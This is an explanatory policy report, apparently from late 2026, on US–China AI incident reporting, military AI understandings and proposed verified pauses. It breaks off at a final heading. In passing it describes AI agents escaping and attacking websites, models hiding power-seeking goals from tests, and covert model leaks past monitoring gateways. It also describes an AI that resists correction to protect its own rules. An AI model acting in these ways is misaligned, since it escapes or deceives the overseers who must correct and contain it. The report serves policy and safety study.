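Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, US officials announced plans for a channel to report AI incidents. The leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 26 September, the two governments then said they would set up the channel, speed up work on military crisis communications, and hold another exchange on the risks and benefits of AI by November (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

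The American and Chinese accounts differed mainly over the dialogue's name. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) gives the American title as the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese account calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". In 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, China's foreign ministry spokesperson says that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American wording, which is not a promise to adopt it. The disagreement is minor, but it shows that the two sides can interpret even a simple agreement differently.

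Former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd told Chinese state television that, as he understood it, the channel was operating by early October. Neither government specified in its announcement which incidents the channel would cover. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November that Bessent said the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI. Neither side appears to have published an agenda or results for a separate AI meeting that month.

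### Why reporting incidents requires less trust

Experts told Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, expects that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would want news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

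A country that reports honestly risks some embarrassment and may reveal a weakness, but it keeps its AI and its lead. A country may lose much more by obeying a limit on development that its rival secretly breaks.

Suppose country A gains 4 by reporting if B also reports honestly and loses 1 if B does not, compared with staying silent. A should then report if it thinks B is more than 20 percent likely to be honest. The payoffs are invented, but the threshold they give is far below the 72 percent in the earlier trust dilemma, where a state feared being at its rival's mercy.

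A can also start by reporting only minor incidents and stop if B does not respond. A would find it harder to correct a mistake if B had used a supposed pause to build superintelligence.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar line when they trusted each other very little. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they signed an agreement in June 1963 to create a direct link, which they began using that August. The link gave each side a faster way to explain an event that the other might mistake for an attack, although it did not remove any weapons.

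AI creates the same danger of mistaken blame. If an American agent escaped and damaged a Chinese hospital, China might assume the US government had ordered the attack. A prompt warning would help Chinese officials contain the agent and give them a reason to wait before retaliating. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, points out that an open Chinese model helped contain OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face, so cooperation can have practical benefits.

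But B could also attack A deliberately and use the channel to claim it was an accident. A would want B to shut the agent down, explain how it escaped and perhaps hand over its logs. The more evidence B provides, the more it reveals about its technology. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### What the channel could reveal about alignment

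An honest incident report is direct evidence that a developer failed to control its AI. As with the Hugging Face attack, a report from B would make a pause easier to agree on if A's engineers had seen similar failures in their own models, and harder if the failure seemed specific to B.

The absence of a report is much less informative. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's laboratories will have a serious incident in a given year. A year without a report lowers that estimate to 43 percent if B would report half of such incidents, but only to 57 percent if B would report one in ten.

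A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then a shared threshold for when to tell each other. They would probably need technical staff as well. Even then, the channel might miss systems that pursue hidden goals but have not yet caused visible harm.

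China and the United States would still learn little about each other's aims, because a country can report every accident honestly and still intend to use obedient AI to coerce its rival. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each side sees the risks and what it can do at home. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

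### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese statement promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". The United States had not yet published its own account.

The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second statement is narrower, because it doesn't rule out an AI acting alone in a small operation.

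VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xi may have agreed to it exactly as Bessent said, but the public has only one side's spoken account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major action and how much a person must do, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation is involved but may have no real control.

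This promise would require more trust than the one from Lima, because an army that lets AI choose targets quickly could gain an advantage over one that waits for human approval, and an outsider would struggle to tell them apart. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The United States wants faster AI-assisted forces too. Chinese state television relayed a CNN report that US forces had nearly boarded a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had misidentified its cargo. A human officer caught the mistake after another review. Both sides have an interest in avoiding such errors, even if neither can see whether the other is avoiding them.

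Military contacts have continued alongside the talks between the leaders. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports two days of talks in Washington in early November on crisis communications, and a meeting in Shanghai later that month on avoiding unsafe encounters. Progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. As of 3 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time that year, at the G20 summit in Miami. The summit was scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026).

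### How chip controls make safety proposals harder to believe

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. When Bessent described the military understanding in his interview, he said that it had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

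A government that expects Chinese AI to be misused or to escape control regards export controls on chips as a safety measure. They may slow a dangerous project and give the United States more time to make its own systems safe. A larger lead would also make it easier for American companies to slow down. The Chinese government, however, sees a rival that calls for caution while denying China the chips it needs to catch up.

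An invented example shows how new controls just before a summit could affect China's judgement of the United States. Suppose Chinese officials think the United States is equally likely to want mainly safety or mainly to stay ahead. They think a government that mainly wants safety would tighten controls just before a summit 40 percent of the time, and one that mainly wants to stay ahead would do so 80 percent of the time. If the United States then tightens controls, their estimate of the chance that it mainly wants safety falls from 50 percent to 33 percent.

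Suppose the United States then proposes that both countries stop at their current levels. A government that wants safety might make this proposal 80 percent of the time, and one that wants to stay ahead might make it 60 percent of the time, because a freeze would preserve its lead. The proposal raises the officials' estimate that the United States wants safety from 33 to only 40 percent, still below where it started. They would learn more from an offer to give up part of the U.S. lead.

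Fu Xiaoqiang, the president of CICIR, repeated the Chinese complaint on 26 November. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain adversaries and called for China to depend less on foreign technology.

Americans have a similar reason to doubt Chinese proposals. The Los Angeles Times describes a fear that China will claim to be behind and win concessions, as Washington now believes China did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Liu's call for American companies to disclose more could reduce the danger, but it could also help China catch up. Each government's proposals would therefore help it in the race even if it sincerely wanted safety.

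The gap between the two countries makes this worse. According to VOA, McGuire said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard in that position may keep racing even if it is certain that the leader has paused, so clearer evidence of American good faith might not stop China from racing.

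The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, but that offer may become less valuable to China over time. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a license, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, it will care less about American permission to buy chips, and American officials will find it harder to estimate how many chips it has.

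## A proposed US–China pause with inspections

Researchers have worked out in some detail how the United States and China might enforce a limit on AI development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

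### The agreement

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the main dates. The two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. In 2035 they pause with AI at the level of top human experts, and in 2040 they restart. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the steps in between:

- **Controlling new chips.** Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors at the factories can see where each chip goes.
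- **Finding existing chips.** Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces. Customer records help to trace the rest. The group expects to find 98.5 percent.
- **Moving the chips.** Both countries put them in licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors can audit.
- **Developing AI together.** From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train stronger models in these centres, up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. Everyone in the world can use the models.
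- **Pausing.** In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the ceiling, and the expert-level AI systems work on alignment, among other problems.

Research also becomes transparent, which makes it harder for either country to gain a lead through a secret discovery.

Unlike a simple freeze, Plan A offers China a near tie, which should appeal to a country that expects to lose the race. But this makes the plan harder for Washington to accept, because if the agreement collapsed in 2037, the United States would face a rival with similar models and the same knowledge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a different halt, also concedes that its plan would give up the American lead, but argues that racing is riskier.

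### Four ways to cheat

Suppose country B has signed the agreement but secretly wants to train a forbidden model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework from a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, in which inspectors from country A check whether B's declarations are accurate and complete. B then has four ways to cheat.

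| What B does | How A could find out |
|---|---|
| Uses chips that A doesn't know about | Factory audits, sales records, satellite images and spies |
| Runs secret work in a declared data centre | Compare what the chips could have done with the work B declares |
| Gives a false description of a training run | Repeat parts of the run and compare the results |
| Describes a run honestly, but the run breaks the rules | Test the model and examine its code and data |

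Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices outside the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A fully developed layer could verify compliance alone, but using several makes cheating harder. If each layer had an independent 30 percent chance of catching B, the six together would catch it 88 percent of the time. If B could silence its staff, disabling the three layers that rely on people, the other three would catch it 66 percent of the time.

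Inspectors concentrate on chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes, frontier training needs huge amounts of compute, and large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. But A would have to show that B has no other chips, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists proving such negative claims among the main challenges. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that governments may refuse to open military data centres. B could also spread a training run over many small sites.

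Suppose B owns a million advanced chips and hides 15,000 of them, or 1.5 percent, the share that Plan A's inspectors might miss. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so B's hidden project could matter. It could also become more capable as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates suggesting that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. B's hidden chips could do what takes all million today after about four years at the slow rate, or about one year at the fast rate.

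The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive advantage. A small secret team would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the whole industry did, though transparent research would let it copy everyone else's discoveries. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain.

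### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Cankaya and colleagues concentrate on secret work in a declared data centre. They propose to record all the traffic between the data centre and the outside world, without letting inspectors read it. The method has five steps:

1. Every cable to the outside passes through a gateway. Inspectors watch the building to make sure that no other connection exists.
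2. The gateway removes places where B could hide messages. For example, it overwrites spare fields in each packet of data and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. It turns the contents into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data. A receives only the hashes.
4. B stores the original data.
5. Later, A picks some hashes at random. B sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computations without showing A the contents.

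A can catch a cheat without checking everything. If a share p of B's records is false and A checks k of them at random, the chance that A finds at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding one, however many records B has.

Neither country has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Passive splitters in the optical fibres give each country a copy of the signal without letting either interfere with it. B can confirm that only hashes go to A, and A can confirm that B has not changed them. Both countries contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can use them to hide a message.

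The gateway is designed to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but B could still do the work inside. Repeating an AI computation also may not give exactly the same answer, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and B could hide information in them to smuggle it out. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable computation would prevent this, and DeepSeek has published software for it with supposedly little loss of speed.

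Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it at about 39 megabits per second, and a typical data centre link carries 100,000. Other groups have built faster versions of some components. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Much of the rest of Plan A's verification system is also still a design.

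| Part of the system | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concentrated chip production and sales records | Exist, but the two countries do not audit them jointly |
| Satellite images of large data centres | Exist |
| Exactly repeatable AI computation | Exists for some systems |
| Monitoring equipment for the licensed data centres | Astral Codex Ten estimated in July that it needed one to two years of work |
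| Gateway that records all traffic | A design, with a partial simulation |
| Facility where B can prove its records without revealing them | A design |

Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist. But the plan's agreement begins in 2029, so governments would have time to build them if they started soon. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research group, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

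### What inspectors can learn about a model

With working equipment, inspectors could establish how many declared chips B has, how much computing those chips did, and which training runs used it. They could also check whether the model they tested is the one B uses by recording a hash of the tested model's weights, selecting real requests from B's traffic, and rerunning them on the tested model. If B had switched to another model, many of the new answers would not match the answers B originally gave.

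A perfect match would not show that the model is aligned. Suppose B's model has learned to seize power if it ever gets a good opportunity, but none has come up. Every recorded answer would still match, because repeating the answers only confirms that this model produced them. Inspectors could also run behavioral tests, but those have the same weaknesses as tests between companies.

### Why a pause needs less confidence in alignment

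A pause reduces the number of untested AI systems that each country has to worry about. Gan divides the monthly risk of catastrophe into two parts:

[h + k × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using AI at its present capability, and k times the speed is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. During a pause the speed is zero, so the second danger disappears, but the first remains until safety research reduces it.

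Suppose, for illustration, that B's present AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each new generation would add an independent 10 percent chance. If both countries pause, A accepts a 2 percent risk from B. If they continue through five more generations, the risk rises to 42 percent, even if B obeys every rule. To keep the total risk at 10 percent, A would need to be about 98 percent confident that each new generation is safe. During a pause, A mainly needs to know that B is not training a stronger model, which inspectors can check more easily than whether a model is safe.

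A still has to worry about the models that B already has. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A relies mainly on containing these models and less on their being aligned. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything they do, guards search visitors for storage devices, and connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. That limit on copying is much stricter than what Cankaya and colleagues can promise. For a one-terabyte model to take even ten years to leak, the hidden channel would have to be about 1,600 times slower than in their worst case.

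Barnett's analysis suggests that 2035 may be late to pause. A model that needs tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and once it exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. Under Plan A, AI that can do expert research would already exist when the pause begins. If B smuggled a copy to its hidden chips, the AI could do the work of many expert researchers for B's secret project. Barnett therefore thinks it would be far less burdensome never to train dangerous models, including those that can greatly speed up AI research. But an earlier pause would give up much of the alignment help that expert-level AI is expected to provide under Plan A.

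One country could also come to dominate the other during a pause, because expert-level AI that obeys its owner can make a country rich. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years the American economy would have grown nine times as much, and the United States could crush China. Plan A therefore restricts AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

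The restart in 2040 requires much more confidence in alignment. According to Astral Codex Ten, the governments should first be very certain that their AI systems are aligned, and could then wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if the systems advised it. The pause gives researchers time to earn that confidence but does not guarantee it.

### How long a pause can last

Inspectors have to catch a violation while the other country can still respond. Gan models a pause in which country A is six months ahead of country B when both stop. If B secretly resumes, A has to find out and restart before B reaches the level where A stopped.

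At first this takes B 12 months, even though it is only six months behind. B had made most of its progress by learning from A, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. In a simple version of the model, with constant speeds, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap, a is how much of it B's own research closes each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that B closes each month by learning from A. With G = 1, a = 0.034 and δ = 0.132, B would close the gap in six months at its initial speed but actually needs 12.

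In the full model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Neither country's AI improves in that time, but B's growing stock of chips would let a secret project advance faster. After a two-year pause, B could catch up in less than half the original time.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his main example, each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival cheats gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If A catches B in time, A restarts and B gets only 1. B therefore has no reason to cheat if A's chance of catching it in time is at least

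(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) = 32 percent

If monitoring finds violations at an average rate of m per month, the chance of catching B within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If w is shorter, m has to be higher to keep the same chance of catching B. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, its gain from cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months B needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each country will pay |
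|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, the last date at which Gan's example supports cooperation. This date changes greatly under different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month that supports cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
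| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| A takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| B has as much compute as A but is still six months behind | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

At half the cost, the model stops applying after month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would end before B could catch up.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's model, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe during a pause from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and makes cheating less tempting. Inspectors could check how much compute B uses for safety research without knowing whether the research has worked.

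Gan chose the values that countries place on survival and control without evidence, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that A can restart immediately, and that B would always have 12 months' warning to respond if A cheated. If that warning period shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4. He also treats overtaking A's frozen AI as decisive, although in his simulation A still reaches the next major milestone first after its scheduled restart. The example lasts three years instead of Plan A's five, and starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, well before Plan A's pause.

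A 32 percent chance of detection deters B only if B weighs costs and benefits as Gan supposes. If B cheats anyway, it succeeds 68 percent of the time, a risk that a government afraid of domination would be unlikely to accept. Under Gan's formulas, reducing B's chance of success to 10 percent would cost about 5.2 even at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would pay.

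Doubts about alignment make a pause more valuable, but strong doubts can also make it harder to enforce, because the threat to restart the race is less believable. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's high estimate of the danger, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A would then rather keep waiting than race, even after catching B cheating. B can predict this, so monitoring does not deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and A's threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then last until month 10.4. At a much lower estimate of the danger, where a race ends in catastrophe 28 percent of the time, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends almost immediately.

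Plan A could slow Gan's clock by limiting chip production. Even if production continued, new chips would go to audited data centres, where B could not easily use them in secret. B could still expel the inspectors and use the chips openly. A would know at once, but the more chips B had, the less time A would have to respond.

### When inspection becomes a threat

Gan counts the resources monitoring uses but not the danger of letting a rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that this danger is why arms control is so rare. If no level of inspection can prove compliance without helping a rival attack, the two countries will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Katzke and Futerman apply this transparency-security tradeoff to AI.

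Iraq is one of their cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors spent seven years checking whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed those services' sites. Iraq then kept inspectors out until 2002. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. Opening every site to inspectors could have reassured Iraq's enemies, but it would also have shown them where to strike.

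The United States and Russia partly avoided this problem under New START, a treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Both countries also had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, so they risked less by revealing some of them.

Hashes could protect secrets during AI inspections roughly as the covers did during warhead inspections. Under Cankaya and colleagues' proposal, A could confirm what B's chips had done without learning B's algorithms or reading its customers' messages. But A would still need to know where the chips are, and it could use a list of data centres to choose targets for an attack. In one design, each chip would prove its approximate location electronically. This would reveal less than a visit, but B could fake the location if it extracted the chip's secret key.

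Friedman doubts that such a system would remove the need for trust. Each country would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes. He also argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a country a reason to stay in the agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran supports his second point. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

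If the countries trusted none of the monitoring devices, Barnett suggests that as a last resort they switch off the chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. The inspectors would learn almost nothing about the software. But both countries would lose the income from their existing AI, and B would still have to show A where its chips were.

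## How a leading state could show it will not use AI to dominate others

Without an agreement to pause, one state may build a far more capable AI than its rivals have and succeed in making it obey. The rivals then have less reason to fear an accident and more reason to fear the state that controls the AI. Even if the leading state has no wish to conquer a rival, it still has to convince the rival of this, because the rival may otherwise attack before the AI is ready.

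### Whether AI could make one state supreme

B fears that A will gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a lead large enough for "complete world domination". A might gain such a lead if AI took over AI research and turned a lead of months into one of years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", A could wreck B's infrastructure or defeat its army, but B could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", A could also find B's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down whatever B fired.

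Fearon doubts that AI would enable one state, A, to disable all of a rival B's nuclear missiles. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that A could never rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and that B could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off any network. Suppose B has 300 nuclear missiles and A has an independent 99 percent chance of disabling each one. On average, three would survive, and the chance that none survives is about 5 percent. For a 90 percent chance of disabling them all, A would need a success rate above 99.96 percent against each missile. These figures would not hold if one flaw in B's command system could disable every missile at once, which is why B would keep that system isolated.

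Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that a state able to defeat any rival might still suffer serious losses in doing so. It could lose cities to surviving warheads or divert resources from an economic boom. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, says there is a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, and cites Hendrycks and colleagues as an example.

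B may attack even if the sceptics are right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb.

Suppose B would lose 20 units of value from a war now and 100 from falling under A's control. B then does better by attacking if it thinks A is more than 20 percent likely to subdue it. A can subdue B only if AI can confer a decisive advantage, A gets it, and A uses it against B. If B gives each step a 50 percent chance, the total is 12.5 percent and B waits. If B becomes certain of the first two, the total rises to 50 percent. To avoid an attack, A then has to persuade B that the chance of hostile use is below 20 percent.

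A therefore doesn't have to reassure B completely. Patell and Guest give this as their main reason for optimism in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its adversaries' survival. They add that if B expects to catch up eventually, A's promise has to last only until then.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

B learns very little from a promise that requires no sacrifice, because an aggressive state would make it too. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the signaling state makes the sacrifice.

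| Signal | When A pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A's president publicly vows to respect other states' sovereignty, and A loses its good name if it attacks. |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A funds research on making AI models refuse to help subdue other states. |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commits itself to paying for that research every year. |
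| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its word | A leaves assets with a third party, which keeps them if A attacks. |

Sunk costs and installment costs cannot show restraint here, because an aggressive state has more to gain from appearing peaceful. Suppose A would lose 20 in a war, and dominating B would be worth 100 to an aggressive A but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained A would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate B. An aggressive state would therefore accept any such cost that a restrained state would accept.

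A penalty for breaking the promise can deter an attack only if it is at least as large as the gain from attacking. Suppose A would lose 40 in trade, alliances and reputation by attacking B. With today's weapons, an aggressive A would gain only 30 from the attack, so it would keep its word. If powerful AI raised the gain to 100, A would come out 60 ahead by attacking, and the penalty would have to be at least 100 to stop it. With a penalty that large, B would be safe without knowing whether A was restrained or aggressive, because even an aggressive A would gain nothing by attacking.

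Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, a version of the commitment problem. AI makes it worse by both raising the gain from breaking a promise and reducing the penalty. A state that dominates the world needs trade and allies less, and a financial penalty that seems huge today may be trivial after years of very fast growth. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profited. A reputation for restraint would make a promise more believable, but President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" works against such a reputation.

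Escrow (leaving assets with a third party) doesn't depend on angry voters or allies, but someone has to decide when A gets its assets back. If A recovers them on a fixed date, it can wait and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, because A could leave them in escrow indefinitely and still use them. A would house many of its chips in a country it does not control and run them remotely. If A attacked B, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A might try to capture them first, but it would then have to strike two countries at once. Outweighing the gains from domination may take far more chips than any government would agree to send abroad.

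### When intentions change

Even a penalty that restrains A's present leaders may not restrain their successors, who might value domination more. Under the earlier payoffs, B attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that A will have such leaders by the time A's AI is ready. If there is an independent 5 percent chance each year of a lasting change to such leaders, the cumulative chance is 19 percent after four years and 23 percent after five. B could therefore attack even if it trusted all of A's current leaders.

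Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. B may also expect the same leaders to become more aggressive as domination becomes feasible, and nobody's past record shows how they would behave with that much power. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because it gives B repeated chances to notice a change.

Law can make a change of policy slower and more visible. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent serious retaliation. It could also tighten the exceptions that let presidents tell only a few senior members about a covert operation, rather than the full intelligence committees. Such laws would need wording that covers AI-directed attacks on other countries. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-directed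 attack could fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

Some of these measures could frighten the rival state. If the United States announced stricter oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, China might conclude that the United States would soon have such weapons. Patell and Guest recognize this danger but think the announcement would be fairly weak evidence that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

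### Removing the option to attack

A could also try to make itself unable to attack, so that its leaders' intentions no longer mattered. One idea is the "active shield", a weapon that fires only after its own sensors detect an attack. The locks that prevent unauthorized people from launching nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they restrain individuals and leave the military as a whole free to launch.

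Both sides would have reasons to deceive the sensors. A could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and B could hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that disables itself on entering B's airspace would be harder to fool, because it would only have to detect its own location. B would still have to check that these weapons made up most of A's arsenal and that A was not building others without the restriction.

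Another idea is to punish a first strike automatically, for instance by cutting the power to A's military data centres. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would similarly return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm could cripple a state that had done nothing wrong. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now give up so much sovereignty, and are not sure it should.

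### Writing sovereignty into a model's specification

A less drastic measure would restrict the AI itself. A developer's model specification sets out how its AI should behave. American developers could add a rule to theirs against helping to violate other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged to respect in the UN Charter. Delaney suggests a stronger clause that would forbid the AI to help the United States overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard.

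B can rely on such a clause only if it can verify both that the model follows the text and that nobody will change the text. Training does not always make models behave as the specification requires, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo some of that training. Inspectors might confirm that A uses the model they tested, but they would also have to rule out a secret model without the clause. A's government could buy or train such a model even if every company kept the clause in its public products. B may not distinguish between the government and the companies anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

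A model that reliably follows its text will also reliably follow a rewritten version. Suppose A's leaders order their AI to help subdue B. If the text still forbids this, the AI helps only when it fails to follow the text, but if the leaders have rewritten the text to allow it, the AI helps only when it follows the text. The chances below are invented.

| Chance that the AI follows its text | Chance that the text stays the same | Chance that the AI helps subdue B |
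|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 34% |
| 99% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 95% | 14% |
| 90% | 40% | 58% |
| 99% | 40% | 60% |

Making the AI much more reliable reduces the danger to B by only four points in the first two rows, while making the text more permanent, as in the third row, reduces it by 20. If the leaders will probably change the text, as in the last two rows, a more reliable AI leaves B slightly worse off. Technical evidence that American models obey their specifications would therefore reassure China only if it came with good evidence about who can rewrite those specifications.

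The government could make changes harder to hide by requiring a public procedure for amending the text, an audit whenever someone removes the clause, and strict limits on who may use a model without it. These rules would depend on institutions that a determined government might ignore. Under Delaney's stronger clause, the AI itself would refuse to help build a successor that lacked the safeguard.

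That clause could increase the risk of losing control, because developers need to be able to change an AI that has the wrong goals, and an AI that protects its own rules might resist them. Patell and Guest warn of this danger and add that the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious rules. They also point out that an AI could refuse every request to attack and still invent something that engineers later turn into a weapon. Banning all such inventions would rule out a lot of useful science.

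### Threatening sabotage instead

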